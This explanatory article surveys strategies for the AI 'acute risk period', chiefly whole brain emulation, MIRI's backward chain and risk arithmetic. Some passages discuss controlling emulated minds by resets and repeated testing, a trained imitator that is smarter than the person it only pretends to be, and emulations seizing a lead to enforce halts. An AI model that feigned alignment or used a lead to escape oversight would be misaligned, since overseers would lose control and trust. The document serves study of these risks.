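# Technologies that could reduce existential risk before AI alignment is solved

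## What is the acute risk period, and how could a technology end it or make it safer?

The acute risk period is the time during which a single careless or hostile developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause a catastrophe for everyone. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers expect that companies or governments will learn to build it before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe. The acute risk period would begin then and last until something reliably prevented anyone from causing such a catastrophe.

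The best-known response to the danger is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Fewer writers have considered whether some other technology could end the period, or at least make it easier to survive. One candidate is whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Another is intelligence amplification, the use of genetic, medical or electronic methods to raise human cognitive ability. Other proposals include ways to verify compliance with agreed limits on AI development, defensive technologies such as better protection against engineered diseases, and AI systems of deliberately limited scope that would help people build protective tools.

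### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." An existential catastrophe is the occurrence of that outcome. Loss of potential matters as much as extinction here, because a protective technology could itself cause such a loss. Bostrom counted permanent "technological arrest" as an existential disaster, so a halt to AI would qualify if it became a permanent halt to technology in general. A surveillance state that nobody could ever remove would also qualify.

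Some definitions of alignment are stricter than others. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes an early one by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who reserved the word for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals." By this definition, a system that faithfully carries out a terrorist's instructions is not aligned, although it does what its user intends. Nielsen also describes a problem that remains under any definition, which he calls the stability problem. Aligning one system does not constrain the systems that other people build. Within a few years, small teams can often outperform AI systems that once took enormous resources to make, so the number of people who could build something dangerous tends to grow.

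The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI able to cause an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. If one laboratory solved alignment for its own products, the period would not end if a rival could still release an unsafe system a year later. An effective worldwide limit on AI development would end the period for as long as the limit held, even with alignment unsolved.

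The acute risk period is the AI part of an older and broader idea, the "time of perils". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) summarises the claim, made by several earlier writers, that humanity is passing through a once-in-history period in which nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI all threaten it, and that it will either reach security or perish.

### MIRI's backward chain

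MIRI (2017) gave the fullest statement of why the acute risk period has to end, and what might end it, in the strategy section of a December fundraising post. It worked backward in eight steps, starting with the outcome it wanted and asking how that would most likely come about, then asking the same about each answer until it reached something people could start doing immediately.

The first step is the goal, which is for humanity to work out the best possible long-run future, taking all sentient beings into account, and bring it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about that future. Anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in the vision and in carrying it out.

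The second step is therefore to give humanity time. MIRI called for a "stable period" in which the people making the decisions could build up the knowledge and abilities they lack. They might improve their judgement and reasoning, and they might also solve the full alignment problem for AGI systems that act autonomously, which is much harder than keeping a limited system under control.

The third step is to end the acute risk period, which has to happen before the stable period can begin. If there is a serious chance that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond under time pressure. MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go very badly if people made them under that pressure, so it put the emergency before the large questions about the future.

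In the fourth step, MIRI expected that people would need a "risk-mitigating technology" to end the acute risk period. It wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this, but did not name them.

MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period, so its fifth step was a project that would use AGI systems on a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks sufficient to end the period. The remaining steps cover what this would require: an aligned AGI no more capable than the tasks demand, a well-run project with a technological lead and a detailed understanding of its own system, and an early choice of AGI designs that people can understand and align.

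The first four steps do not depend on the fifth, so someone can agree that humanity needs a stable period, and a technology to reach it, while doubting that AGI is the best tool or will be the first available. In the post, MIRI did not argue for its expectation about which technology would arrive first, and it acknowledged that it had not yet written up much of its thinking in detail. In a footnote, MIRI said that other paths to a good outcome were less probable, but probable enough that the world should put some resources into them.

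In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well, and was not a plan. MIRI itself was working on the eighth step and was not trying to build AGI. Bensinger also explained that "minimal aligned AGI" meant aligned AGI with minimal capabilities, not AGI with minimal alignment, as some readers had thought. Capabilities are kept minimal because each extra one gives the developers one more thing to align.

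In the discussion below that post, a reader named Issa asked which technologies MIRI had in mind. Issa guessed whole brain emulation and intelligence enhancement, and asked whether there were others. MIRI had already told Issa that some of these topics were sensitive and that it had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. As of August 2026, the discussion contained no reply to Issa's question.

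The closest published answer is Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a wiki that MIRI researchers used to explain their ideas. It lists events that could decisively improve humanity's prospects, including intelligence enhancement strong enough to make the best enhanced people clearly smarter than anyone alive now, and an AGI of limited scope that could create emulations of human researchers. Issa's guess therefore looks right, with two qualifications. In the emulation case, AGI still comes first. Creating the emulated researchers also would not by itself end the acute risk period, because they would still have to solve alignment, though with far more working time.

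The claim that only a technology can end the acute risk period is also open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares have since called for a global ban on advanced AI, as Bostrom (2026) recounts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Under that approach, a political agreement would end the period, and technology would support the agreement by making it enforceable.

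### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

MIRI's fourth step raises the practical question of whether people can influence which comes first when a protective technology and a dangerous one are both on the way. Bostrom argued in 2002 that they can. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

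He thought a complete ban was close to impossible for a technology that is feasible and commercially valuable and that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal for others. He argued that people could still control how fast technologies are developed and, to some extent, in what order. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, whatever its other benefits.

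Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concluded that it should come early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help defend against destructive nanotechnology (tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere). Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might usefully come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through "uploading", his word for whole brain emulation (WBE), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. He also recommended intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance.

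That list shows how hard it can be to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Nielsen doubts that many people would now include superintelligence, and notes that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others have told him they are obviously dangerous, because companies or governments could use them to influence what people think. Even a missile shield, which destroys only incoming missiles, could tempt its owner to strike first.

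These examples do not refute the policy, but they show that a label like "defensive" is a forecast of how people will use something. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly revisit such forecasts. He also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, since a front-door lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar.

Nielsen's account of markets helps explain why protective technologies need deliberate support. After three de Havilland Comet airliners crashed in the aircraft's first year, the Comet never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers learned quickly. Passengers could see the danger and avoid it, so manufacturers profited from safety. But nobody earns much by preventing harm that is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product, and the harm from an existential catastrophe has all of those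 features.

### Ending the period, buying time and lowering the yearly risk

A technology can help in three ways. It can end the acute risk period, either by making it reliably impossible for anyone to build a catastrophic AI or by bringing about a solution that everyone adopts. It can delay the building of such an AI. Or it can lower the yearly risk of catastrophe without shortening the period. Some proposals do more than one of these. A verified pause in AI development, for instance, would delay the building of a catastrophic AI and would probably also lower the yearly risk while it lasted.

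Suppose, for illustration, that the acute risk period would last ten years and that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 3% in each year. The chance of getting through one year is 97%, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. That leaves a total risk of about 26%. In general, with a yearly risk r and a period of T years, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ.

If a defensive technology halves the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total risk over ten years is about 14%. If another technology ends the period after five years, with the yearly risk still at 3%, the total is also about 14%. These totals are nearly equal because, for small yearly risks, the total depends almost entirely on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years (r × T). Doing both reduces the total to about 7%.

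Ending the period halfway through and halving the risk in every year reduce the total risk about equally only if the annual risk is constant, which it may well not be. Suppose it is 1% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five, as more groups become able to build dangerous systems. The ten-year total is still about 26%. Ending the period after five years reduces that to about 5%, while halving the risk in every year reduces it to 14%. If the more dangerous years come first, ending the period after five years still leaves a total of about 23%. A technology that can end the period is therefore worth far more if it arrives before the worst years, so it matters a lot how soon each candidate could be ready.

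The sums above also assume that ending the period is safe. State risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, and transition risk is the one-off danger of leaving it. If the technology that ends the period after five years has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when first used, the total risk rises from 14% to about 23%. At a transition risk of a little over 14%, humanity would be no better off than if it had waited out all ten years.

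### When a delay helps

Buying time differs from the other two effects because extra years don't reduce risk by themselves. In the table, a five-year pause comes before the same ten-year period. The pause is either as dangerous as the years that follow or much less dangerous. People either accomplish nothing during it or do enough work to shorten the later period by five years.

| Five-year pause | Years that follow | Total risk |
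|---|---|---|
| None | 10 at 3% | 26% |
| 3% a year, nothing accomplished | 10 at 3% | 37% |
| 0.5% a year, nothing accomplished | 10 at 3% | 28% |
| 3% a year, work succeeds | 5 at 3% | 26% |
| 0.5% a year, work succeeds | 5 at 3% | 16% |

A low-risk five-year pause in which nobody makes progress gives people five more years of life, which is worth something, but they still face the same danger afterward. Even a pause in which people make progress may not be enough if it is as risky as the later years it removes. Roughly, a pause lowers total risk when its length multiplied by its yearly risk is less than the number of later years it removes multiplied by their yearly risk. If the later years carry a 3% risk each, a five-year pause with a yearly risk of 0.5% has to remove only about ten months of the later period to be worthwhile. If the pause also carries a 3% yearly risk, it has to remove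 more than five years.

Bostrom reached a related result in a 2026 paper that asked when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations out of the calculation. On this view, waiting is very harmful, because about 170,000 people die every day and he assumes that a successful launch would prevent most such deaths. In his model, the optimal delay is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so it is best to launch early unless the initial risk is extremely high, in which case it can be best never to launch. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays, but would still have to consider what a delay would accomplish.

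Bostrom also lists ways a pause could increase risk. Development could move to less scrupulous groups or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that progress resumed with a sudden jump when the pause ended. Enforcement could require a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. Each would raise the yearly risk during the pause, or the risk just after it, so more useful work would have to be done during the pause to justify it.

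Lowering the yearly risk can make it worth waiting longer to launch. One earlier model that Bostrom reviews weighs the background risk of waiting against the chance that a launch goes wrong. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of waiting would lower the chance of surviving to launch. Suppose that safety work cuts the chance of a failed launch by about 10% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is best to wait until the chance of failure has fallen to about 1%. With a background risk of 3% a year, as in the example above, it is best to launch when the chance of failure is about 23%.

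## How would emulated human minds reduce the risk from AI?

Much of the case for whole brain emulation (WBE) is that it would let more work be done in the time available. To make an emulation, researchers would scan a person's brain in great detail, work out from the scan how each part behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body. If the model were accurate enough, it would have the original person's memories, skills and values. Nobody has done this for a human brain.

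Because an emulation is software, its operators could easily copy it, turning one trained engineer into ten thousand. They could also run it on faster hardware. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through almost three years in a day. They could pause it, save its state and restart it from that point later. They could record the activity of every simulated neuron, or alter the model and see what changed. These abilities would make an emulation powerful, but several would also give its operators great control over it.

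### What emulations would do

The most direct proposal is to emulate skilled alignment researchers and let them work on the problem. A hundred copies of one researcher, each running at a hundred times human speed, would do ten thousand years of work in one year.

Emulated minds could also supervise AI systems. Developers often train AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and the system learns to produce ones they rate highly. Human raters are slow and expensive. Participants at a workshop held by Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technologies, suggested that whole brain emulation could provide new kinds of feedback and oversight that scale with the AI (*2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). An emulation would also give alignment researchers a complete description of how one person would respond to any situation,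 whereas they now have only samples of what people say and do.

Another proposed benefit is that emulations would do the work that companies would otherwise build AGI to do. Companies want AGI because it would be fast, cheap labour that they could copy, and emulations would be too. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that this works only if an emulation costs no more than AGI.

Even cheap emulations might not reduce AI research. At the same workshop, the economist Robin Hanson predicted an economy made up mostly of copies of the most productive humans, working long hours for subsistence wages. Such an economy could grow so fast that it spent more on AI in total, even if AI received a smaller share of its income. If emulations instead had rights to rest, fair pay and resignation, employers would again want a machine that needed none of these, so emulations would replace AGI most completely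 in a world that treated them badly.

The most ambitious idea is to turn an emulation into a trustworthy superintelligence. Its operators would make a small change to the emulated brain, test whether the person thought better and still had the same character, and keep or discard the change. After many rounds, they might have a superintelligence that had human values from the start, so nobody would have to specify them in a program. But brains did not evolve to be easy to edit, and a change that improves reasoning could alter motives in ways the tests miss.

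### Emulation as a platform for building safe AI

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who both worked at MIRI, developed the strategic argument in a talk at the AGI-11 conference in 2011. MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript. Salamon described a world with emulations as unstable in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so such a world will end up with either AGI or a lasting halt to AGI research.

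She considered the present world unstable too. The stable outcomes on her list were human extinction, totalitarianism, and an intelligence explosion, either controlled by people or not. (In an intelligence explosion, AI improves its own design and each improved version makes further improvements.) She therefore asked whether developing emulations first would make a good final outcome more likely, and thought it probably would.

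Salamon's main reason was that emulations could give the leader in an AI race more working time before rivals caught up. Developers in an arms race have an incentive to neglect safety to stay ahead. Salamon pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race developed emulations first and ran them at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would provide 4,000 years of working time. Even a three-month lead at a hundred times human speed would provide 25 years.

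That multiplication overstates the benefit. Laboratory experiments and the computers used to test AI designs would not speed up. A rival could wipe out the lead overnight by stealing the emulation files. Nobody knows whether a human mind could work for centuries and stay sane, and restarting it from a saved copy would lose whatever it had since learned but not written down. But much alignment research is theoretical, and 25 years of theoretical work in three months would still be a large gain.

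Salamon also saw an advantage in computers not speeding up along with the researchers. To someone thinking a thousand times faster than normal, an experimental AI would seem to run a thousand times slower, which would make it easier to monitor. In the abstract of a related talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she added that emulated researchers would have far more thinking time for each unit of computing power, so they would have more reason to work out a design they understood and less reason to rely on brute force. She also expected that people could prepare for emulations by using what they already know about human psychology to choose candidates and design institutions with good incentives.

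Salamon also made the more disturbing suggestion that operators could repeatedly put an emulated person in a situation, observe the response and restart the person from the same saved state, until they knew what that person would do. They could then give copies narrow roles in which their behaviour was predictable. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time. She accepted that moral objections might rule out this method, but argued that emulations would have advantages even without it. For example, copies of the same person might find it easier to coordinate, and people who could live indefinitely might care more about the distant future.

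She was least sure whether anyone could make WBE come first, because the same research would also help people build brain-like AI. In her abstract, she mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought WBE would allow a safer path to AGI. The poll is weak evidence because the participants had chosen to attend a workshop at a conference on such technologies.

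### Would emulated researchers make the same mistakes?

If human researchers have a certain probability of accidentally building a catastrophic AI, then faithful copies of them should have the same probability. Working faster would not by itself lower it. If emulations made both safety research and AI development ten times faster, ten years of work at a 3% yearly risk would fit into one year with the same opportunities for error, so the total risk from AI would still be about 26%. People would still benefit from spending fewer years exposed to nuclear war and other background dangers while they waited.

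To reduce the risk from AI, whole brain emulation (WBE) has to change how people develop AI, as well as how fast. If emulations greatly extended one group's lead over its competitors, that group could spend most of the lead on safety. A developer who did that today would risk falling behind. The group could also assign most of its emulated researchers to alignment and choose especially cautious people to emulate. Those researchers would have plenty of time to think and relatively little computing power, so they would also be more likely to insist on understanding their designs.

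Having emulations would not guarantee any of this. If several rivals developed them at about the same time, each would have the same incentive as before to put safety second, and the objection would hold. The case for WBE is therefore much stronger if one careful group, or several cooperating groups, develops it well ahead of everyone else.

### Two transitions instead of one

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought starting with emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence less risky. But the world would still face a transition to AI later, and he thought it unclear whether the combined risk of both transitions would be smaller than the risk of going straight to AI.

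Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the transition to emulations carries a 5% risk, developing emulations first reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk of the later AI transition below about 16%. If the transition to emulations carries a 10% risk, the later risk has to fall below about 11%. If it carries a 20% risk, developing emulations first cannot reduce the total risk, even if it makes the later transition safe.

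The main reply is that emulations would make the second transition, to AI, safer. Bostrom acknowledged that they could extend the leading group's advantage, which might let it develop AI with little interference from others. Emulated people might also use their lead to enforce a long halt, delaying the transition to AI until they were ready. However, the first transition, to emulations, might be quite sudden. An almost complete emulation could be useless while a complete one could do a skilled person's job, so millions of new workers might appear with little warning.

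Bostrom thought that promoting WBE made more sense for people who doubted that humans would solve the control problem, his term for the problem of making a superintelligence do what its creators intend. It made less sense for those who worried about a second transition, AI that borrows from the brain, or a world of many competing powers. Promoting WBE also made more sense if emulations and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, because extra funding for emulation would probably not change the order if they were likely to arrive decades apart.

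### Alignment as gradual uploading

Most advocates treat emulation as a tool for solving alignment. In 2025 one advocate suggested that aligning an AI with someone might be just a slower way of uploading that person, and called this view "uploadism". It combines two claims, that an emulation is sufficient for alignment and that one is necessary, and each has a weak and a strong form.

| | Weak form | Strong form |
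|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | An emulation and its original can be almost perfectly aligned. |
| Necessary | In practice, it is very hard to align a smarter system with a typical person unless it is built around an emulation of that person. | Only an emulation could be a perfectly aligned successor. |

The advocate was confident about weak sufficiency, because an emulation that gained supreme power would want its original to survive and would protect that person, unless someone had mistreated it or run it in isolation until it went insane. Strong sufficiency seemed to the advocate roughly true of some people and false of others, since nothing forces people to cooperate with their copies. Strong necessity seemed plausible but far from certain.

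Emulation is arguably necessary because an AI serving someone in unfamiliar situations has to predict what that person would want. If a person's values are about as complicated as their whole mind, running that mind may be the only way to predict this exactly. An AI that learned someone's wishes by observation would then gradually become an emulation of them.

Friends and altruists seem to be counterexamples, because they help people without containing copies of them. The advocate replied that close friends do model each other in detail, and that most altruists care less about other people than those people care about themselves.

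A critic objected that the necessity claim rests on a disputed view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. There may be facts about the correct way to turn someone's vague and conflicting wishes into definite goals. If so, programmers could in principle use them without emulating anyone, and an emulation of a person with no talent for philosophy might never discover them. The advocate answered that only some of the emulated people would need to discover these facts, and that they would have plenty of time after the acute risk period.

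Under the 2025 proposal, developers would train a model to imitate a person by predicting what they would do, without having to scan a brain. The danger is that predicting a person can be harder than being one, because a good predictor has to judge how likely every possible action is. Training could therefore produce a model that is smarter than the person and only plays their part, which Yudkowsky has compared to an alien actress. To make prediction easier, the developers would also give the model recordings of the person's brain activity, then gradually replace them with older recordings so that the model had to work out more for itself. They would train it from scratch, because a large existing model might already be much smarter than the person.

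Nobody has shown that this would produce a faithful copy. The recordings would miss memories that the person did not recall during recording, and probably many of the signals from deep brain regions and the body that affect motivation. The usual reason for trusting an emulation is that it is the same person as someone trustworthy, but that reason is much weaker for a model trained to imitate behaviour.

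### Keeping emulated people trustworthy

The values of even a perfect copy of a human mind could change. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, in surroundings unlike anything its original had known. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a talk in which Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford used evolutionary theory to analyse this value drift. For example, an emulation that liked copying itself would soon outnumber one that did not. Avramidou argued that people could shape the emulations' environment so that the changes turned out well for humans. Operators could also restore an emulation to an earlier state, but that would erase useful learning along with the drift. Some drift may be harmless, since people usually approve of how their values have changed, although they judge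 by their new values.

Power could also corrupt emulated people. Large differences in power have often led to abuse, and someone who could think a thousand times faster than everyone else and make copies of themselves would be more powerful than any past ruler. Advocates reply that a project should emulate many people, who could restrain one another as people do now.

To reduce the risk from AI, the emulations would have to be of different people, because a million copies of one person would be more like a dictator than a society. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might help to solve global coordination problems, but they might also override human values.

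A project could also choose the wrong people, since an accurate copy of a cruel or fanatical person would be cruel or fanatical too. Careful screening would help, but any selection would be controversial. For example, candidates chosen for their philosophical ability would probably be less religious than the general population, and many people would object to giving them so much influence. The first project also wouldn't control whom later projects copied. Hanson predicts that employers would mostly copy the most productive people, who would not necessarily have good character. One advantage of WBE is that people have long experience of recognising and restraining bad people, but no comparable experience with an AI whose goals are nothing like a human's. A varied society of emulations could recognise and restrain its own bad members in the same way.

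Competition from less human minds is harder to deal with. A company that employed only emulations would probably lose to one that designed minds from scratch to hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Emulations might also lose their humanity by competing with one another. Salamon, drawing on an essay by Bostrom, warned that people might learn to engineer job skills separately from the traits that now come with them, and that competition could then eliminate those traits. Advocates answer that emulated people could secure laws against reckless designs, or that the first group could use its lead to stop its rivals. Both answers assume that emulations will have to establish limits on AI development before less human minds overtake them.

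### The moral status and treatment of emulations

The philosopher Robert Long told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare, because they would be so similar to humans that people could regard them as conscious and deserving of moral consideration. Some people doubt that any software could be conscious, but if emulations are, some of the procedures that would make them useful are hard to defend.

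*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company builds her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her for the equivalent of millions of years. For part of that time, her mind is like a dreaming or psychotic person's. Once she can think coherently, the company repeatedly deceives her into believing she has escaped into the real world, to see what she will do. Whenever it dislikes her choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or anxiety when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also finds that she is best at many bureaucratic tasks when she believes she has just returned from a nice holiday. Eventually it sells copies of her, including special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

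Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that people should delay developing them until they have resolved the ethical problems. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Their argument poses a problem for the strategic case for emulations. Salamon thought emulations could be a safe platform partly because researchers could restart a mind and test it again until its behaviour was predictable.

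Emma is a composite with no single original, so she inherits no particular person's values. An emulation of one trusted volunteer might need far less correction, and the volunteer could agree in advance to some resets and tests. Even with that consent, the emulation might change its mind after waking up, and the first attempts could well produce damaged minds that suffer before anyone gets the process right.

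Someone with a private server could also torture emulated people in secret and copy the victims as often as they liked. Some opponents consider this reason enough to slow down WBE, whatever its effect on AI safety. Supporters reply that governments would have to monitor powerful computers to prevent such abuse, and that the same monitoring would make it harder to develop dangerous AI in secret. But people who exist only on someone else's computer cannot easily strike or rebel, so they could do little to make a government protect them.

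Participants in the 2023 workshop hoped that recognising the sentience of emulations would prepare people to recognise it in other artificial minds. In Bradley and Saad's story, most people ignore or deny Emma's consciousness, as people have often done with animals.

### The Foresight workshops

Foresight Institute invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire in May 2023 to consider whether faster progress on WBE could reduce the risk from AI. Its organisers thought the strategy could work only if AGI was not about to arrive, a concerted effort could bring WBE forward significantly, and doing so would not create other risks or ethical problems. The participants did not establish that any of these conditions held. Their AGI forecasts varied, but they tended to consider an early arrival plausible. They thought emulations might help solve alignment, but that a better understanding of human cognition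 might also speed up AI.

They agreed most clearly that someone should update the WBE roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. They also voted for the most promising of the projects they had drafted. The winners, which received grants of $1,000 to $3,000, were a survey of brain-imaging methods, a plan to emulate a very simple set of neurons, and a study of how brain-computer interfaces might help with AI safety.

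About sixty people attended a second workshop in Berkeley in May 2024. Rao reports that they compared high-fidelity emulation, which relies on detailed biological models of the brain, with low-fidelity emulation, in which developers train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity. They also compared it with other approaches, including enhancing human intelligence and giving AI systems social traits such as empathy.

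In their comparison, the participants credited high-fidelity emulation with solving alignment, reasoning that a sufficiently accurate copy of a human would be aligned with humans. But they were already interested in the approach, and their comparison leaves out the problems of drift, power and selection. They also recognised that high-fidelity emulation might arrive too late if AGI came within 5 to 20 years.

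They thought that low-fidelity emulation might be ready sooner, but worried that it would behave unreliably in situations unlike those in its training data. They were also less sure how to test whether it was conscious, and feared that the data and models could enable abuse. The group that studied high-fidelity emulation considered it safer than low-fidelity emulation, but thought that combining the two could be useful.

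## Would research on brain emulation speed up dangerous AI?

To copy a brain, researchers would have to learn a great deal about how brains work, and AI developers could use that knowledge long before anyone finished a copy. They might build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular one. Such a system could learn as well as a human and have no human values. In that case, research on whole brain emulation (WBE) would have led to dangerous AI sooner instead of reducing the risk.

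Some supporters of WBE share this worry. Randal Koene of Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, warned at a workshop that the research might reveal the crucial insights into intelligence that make superintelligent AI possible (Carboncopies, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*).

Bostrom thought neuromorphic (brain-like) AI would be the most dangerous kind. Eth (2017) summarises his reasoning in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. An AGI designed from the ground up, which Eth calls de novo AGI, may have a structure clean enough for programmers to give it the values they choose. A neuromorphic AGI would be messier and so harder to align. An emulation might be messier still, but it would inherit the original person's compassion and other values, which a neuromorphic AGI would not. Bostrom therefore suggested that it might be better to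 promote de novo AGI, even if an emulation would be safer, because work towards emulation also helps people build neuromorphic AGI.

The contrast between clean and messy designs is weaker now than when Bostrom wrote. Today's large language models are de novo AI in Eth's sense, but developers train them instead of writing out how they should think, and nobody fully understands what happens inside them. The other half of the argument still holds, because a partial copy of a brain could easily leave out whatever makes people kind.

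### Eth's three routes to AGI

Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale University, asked which technologies each route depends on, hoping to find one that would favour emulation.

| Route | How people would build it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Programmers devise the algorithms themselves. | Computer hardware and AI research |
| Neuromorphic AGI | Programmers borrow key features of the brain. | Hardware and neuroscience, mainly general principles |
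| WBE | Researchers scan one person's brain and run a model of it. | More hardware, neuroscience in much finer detail, and nanoscale neural probes |

He drew the expected safety of the three as a J-shaped curve, which falls as a design becomes somewhat brain-like, then rises steeply as it approaches a complete copy of a brain. He based the curve on his judgement rather than on data.

Nanoscale neural probes are the one item that only WBE seems to need. These devices would be small enough to record what happens inside living neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons). Researchers would use huge numbers of them at once, but nobody had made any when Eth wrote. He argued that much of the brain's computation takes place inside cells, and that neurons influence one another through some 200 uncommon chemical signals as well as about ten common ones. Electron microscopes can show a brain's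 structure but cannot record its activity because they destroy it, and MRI, which leaves the brain intact, is far too coarse. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining destructive scans with laboratory experiments on neurons, but Eth doubted that this would yield enough detail.

He recognised that the probes would also help neuromorphic AGI arrive before de novo AGI, but argued that they were more likely to move whole brain emulation (WBE) ahead of neuromorphic AGI than to move neuromorphic AGI ahead of de novo AGI. Neuromorphic AGI and WBE have a lot in common, so they would probably arrive close together, while de novo AGI might arrive much earlier or later than both. Suppose the probes bring WBE forward by three years relative to neuromorphic AGI, and neuromorphic AGI forward by three years relative to de novo AGI. If neuromorphic AGI would otherwise have arrived two years before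 WBE, WBE now comes first. If de novo AGI would otherwise have arrived ten years before neuromorphic AGI, it still arrives seven years before it.

The weak point is the assumption that the probes would help emulators more than neuromorphic developers. Eth observed that neuromorphic developers do not need every detail, because they can invent the rest once they have the general principles. Recording living circuits in fine detail would be an excellent way to find those principles, so the probes might give neuromorphic developers the last thing they needed while emulators still had years of work left. Eth supported speeding up WBE only if this did not make neuromorphic AGI more likely to come first, and he did not show that the probes would meet that condition.

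### Partial brain emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong, makes a more pessimistic argument. Its author, who appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, thinks a finished emulation would be worth its considerable risks, but objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way. He also warns that he is not an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

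His central concept is the partial brain emulation, a model of some part or aspect of the brain that helps make human brains powerful, or the knowledge needed to build such a model. It does not have to talk or think. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count.

Benson-Tilsen expects partial emulations to come well before a whole one because brains have many components and some are much harder to study than others. Researchers will gradually get better scans, better models of cells and a better grasp of the brain's algorithms, but a few difficult parts will remain unsolved for years. Meanwhile, AI developers could use whatever already works. They do not need the result to be human or even to resemble a brain, so they can use fragments that are useless to researchers trying to emulate a whole brain. They also have the staff, computers and experience to turn these fragments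 into a product.

He concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and that only nearly complete success would help. Most projects that make serious progress will stop within that range. A project that aims at WBE has to produce dangerous partial emulations along the way. Ordinary neuroscience worries him less, because he thinks it is unlikely to produce them soon.

If a project has a 5% chance of finishing in time to help, and does the same harm whether or not it finishes, it does more good than harm only if the benefit of success is more than twenty times the harm. This condition is hard to meet if partial emulations bring AGI forward by years, but easy if they do so by hours. Benson-Tilsen doesn't estimate how much faster AI would develop.

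One commenter objected that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen answered that however careful the original project was, somebody else could take its model of the mouse's cortex (the brain's outer layer), make it many times larger and train it like any other AI.

### Could emulators avoid helping AI developers?

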